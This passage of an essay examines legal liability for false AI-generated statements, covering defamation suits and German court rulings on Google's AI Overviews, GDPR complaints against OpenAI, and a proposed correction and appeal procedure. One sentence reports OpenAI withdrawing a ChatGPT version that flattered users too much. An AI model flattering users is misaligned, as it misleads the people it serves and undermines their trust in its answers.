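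Keene also has to prove actual malice. He says that he first complained in May 2025, that Google apologised privately, and that false answers continued until September 2026. A federal judge allowed part of his case to proceed that month and treated whether a disclaimer was present as a disputed fact. The case was still at an early stage when he amended his complaint in October.

### Google's own words

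German law can require a company to stop making a false statement without proof that the company was at fault. In May 2026 the Munich Regional Court (LG München I) granted two publishers most of the injunction they wanted against Google, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The judges treated the AI Overviews as Google's own statements because Google controlled the system and the overviews made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. They said Google could have compared the overviews with those pages without contacting anyone.

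Google argued that users knew they should check AI answers and had links for doing so. The judges replied that being able to disprove a statement doesn't excuse whoever made it, and that overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. They also didn't accept the changed overview as a permanent fix, because Google could not rule out that its software would repeat the old claims. Google plans to appeal, according to *Google found responsible for AI-generated search results*.

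A Berlin court took a narrower view a few days later in a trademark dispute over AI answers that recommended cheaper versions of branded perfumes. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) explains that the court did not treat the answers as Google's own advertising because they stayed close to the search results and linked a source for each statement. The cases involved different laws, but they suggest that a company takes on more responsibility when its AI's answers go beyond their sources. Germany's highest civil court may clarify this. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026) reports that another court has allowed an appeal to it in a related case.

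A disclaimer is a reasonable warning before anyone has found an error, but it doesn't identify which answers are wrong. Once Keene has identified a false statement, Google knows about it and its readers don't. The strongest argument for excusing the company, that it can't check every answer in advance, no longer applies to that statement. Google should be responsible for investigating it and keeping it from returning.

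### What European law covers

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, comes closest to giving people a right to correct a chatbot. It requires personal data to be accurate, and people can ask a company to correct data about them. noyb (2025) cited the accuracy rule in the complaint it filed for Holmen with Norway's regulator. It wants OpenAI to delete the false output and adjust its model. It also argues that adding a small disclaimer doesn't satisfy the rule, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT's defamatory AI hallucinations*.

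Ireland's regulator now handles the case, and noyb still listed it as pending about 20 months after filing. The older complaint about the date of birth also went to Ireland and was pending in late 2025. Regulators have therefore not settled what a correction would require of a model. Lawyers also disagree about when an invented statement counts as personal data. Jansen argues in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that it depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional.

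The GDPR covers only living individuals, so the Munich publishers could not use it. Companies can still sue under national law, but this is slow and expensive.

The Digital Services Act doesn't give people a right to have a false AI answer corrected. In August 2026 the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, according to Heute's *EU greift durch* (2026). Only Google Search and Bing had received that status before, according to CHIP Online's *ChatGPT için kritik karar* (2026). The status requires OpenAI to assess and reduce broad risks, but the rights to reasons and an appeal that social network users have don't cover a false answer from a search engine. The AI Act doesn't give people a right to a correction either. According to LG München I, it lets them complain to a regulator in addition to using other laws.

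The widest gap in these laws is for false answers that aren't about a person. If a chatbot tells a parent the wrong dose of a medicine and the child is harmed, the parent may be able to sue. But a pharmacist who notices the mistake before any harm occurs has no right under these laws to make the company correct it.

### What developers offer now

Most chatbots have a button for marking a bad answer, but users who press it usually get no decision or explanation. People can use a form to ask OpenAI to remove personal data from ChatGPT's answers, and Google has a form for legal complaints. This process can be slow, as the German publishers found. Their lawyers emailed Google on 2 February 2026, then used the online form after Google replied that it could not handle complaints sent to that address. A similar overview appeared on 10 February, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

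Developers also publish reports on some failures that affect many people. In 2025 OpenAI explained why it had withdrawn a version of ChatGPT that flattered users too much, and Anthropic described three technical faults that had made Claude's answers worse. These reports help outsiders understand what went wrong, but someone like Keene can't use them to find out what happened to his complaint. No major developer is known to publish a full record of the false statements people report.

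### A complete correction procedure

A company could build a better procedure from methods that others already use:

1. **Record the error.** The company gives the report a number and saves the question, answer, model version and retrieved pages. The person reporting it identifies the false sentence, supplies any evidence and declares any interest in the subject.
2. **Act quickly on serious accusations.** If no page supports an accusation against a living person, the company suppresses it immediately, as Wikipedia's editors do with unsourced ones. It blocks the accusation, not the name.
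3. **Decide within a month and give reasons.** The GDPR normally sets this deadline for requests about personal data. The reply explains where the error came from and what the company changed.
4. **Retest the answer.** Testers ask reworded questions in several languages, with and without web search. They repeat the test whenever the company changes the model.
5. **Publish the result.** A public log lists the type of error, the cause, the repair and the test results. Unlike Wikipedia's edit history, it leaves out the person's name unless they agree to include it.
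6. **Allow an outside appeal.** An independent body can inspect the saved record and order a correction within 90 days, the normal limit for platform disputes in the EU.

In Keene's case, the company would have had to answer his complaint of 27 May 2025 by 27 June, the date of another false AI statement cited in his lawsuit. A test of 149 reworded questions could have caught that error if such errors appeared in at least 2% of answers. The test could easily miss a rarer error, so the company should keep the case open for new reports.

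Outside appeals should have more force than they do on social networks, where platforms can ignore the rulings. They should also be decided independently of the model, unlike Grokipedia's change requests. When a false answer makes a serious accusation, the company could notify the users who received it, as Facebook did for some COVID-19 posts.

### When interested people flood the system

Companies, politicians and governments would use such a procedure to remove answers they disliked. In 2023 Google sued a group that it accused of filing thousands of false copyright complaints to remove competitors' websites from Google's search results. Activists could also ask their followers to submit the same complaint, and a developer might then delete true statements to clear its backlog.

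The company should judge a report by whether the evidence supports the correction, not by whether the person making it has an interest in the outcome. Keene has an obvious interest in not being called a murderer, but he also knows a great deal about whether he is in prison. The company can combine identical reports into one case and publish requests from governments and large organisations in the log. If Kennedy's health department asked a chatbot to stop contradicting the CDC's page on autism, the department would have to produce a study that researchers could check.

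The company also needs a rule for claims that nobody can prove. LG München I required Google to support claims that seriously damaged the publishers' reputation. But the publishers had to disprove a claim that they worked with a debt collector, because the court did not find it damaging enough, and they failed to do so. A correction procedure could divide the burden of proof the same way, which would protect people from unsupported accusations without letting them delete every unflattering detail.

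Companies can handle large numbers of requests, though doing so is expensive. Since a 2014 ruling by the EU's highest court, people have asked Google to remove millions of links from searches for their names, and Google has refused roughly half. Those requests also show why others besides the person complaining should be heard. A journalist whose accurate story disappears from a chatbot's answers has as much reason to appeal as someone the chatbot has falsely accused, so the outside body should accept cases from both.
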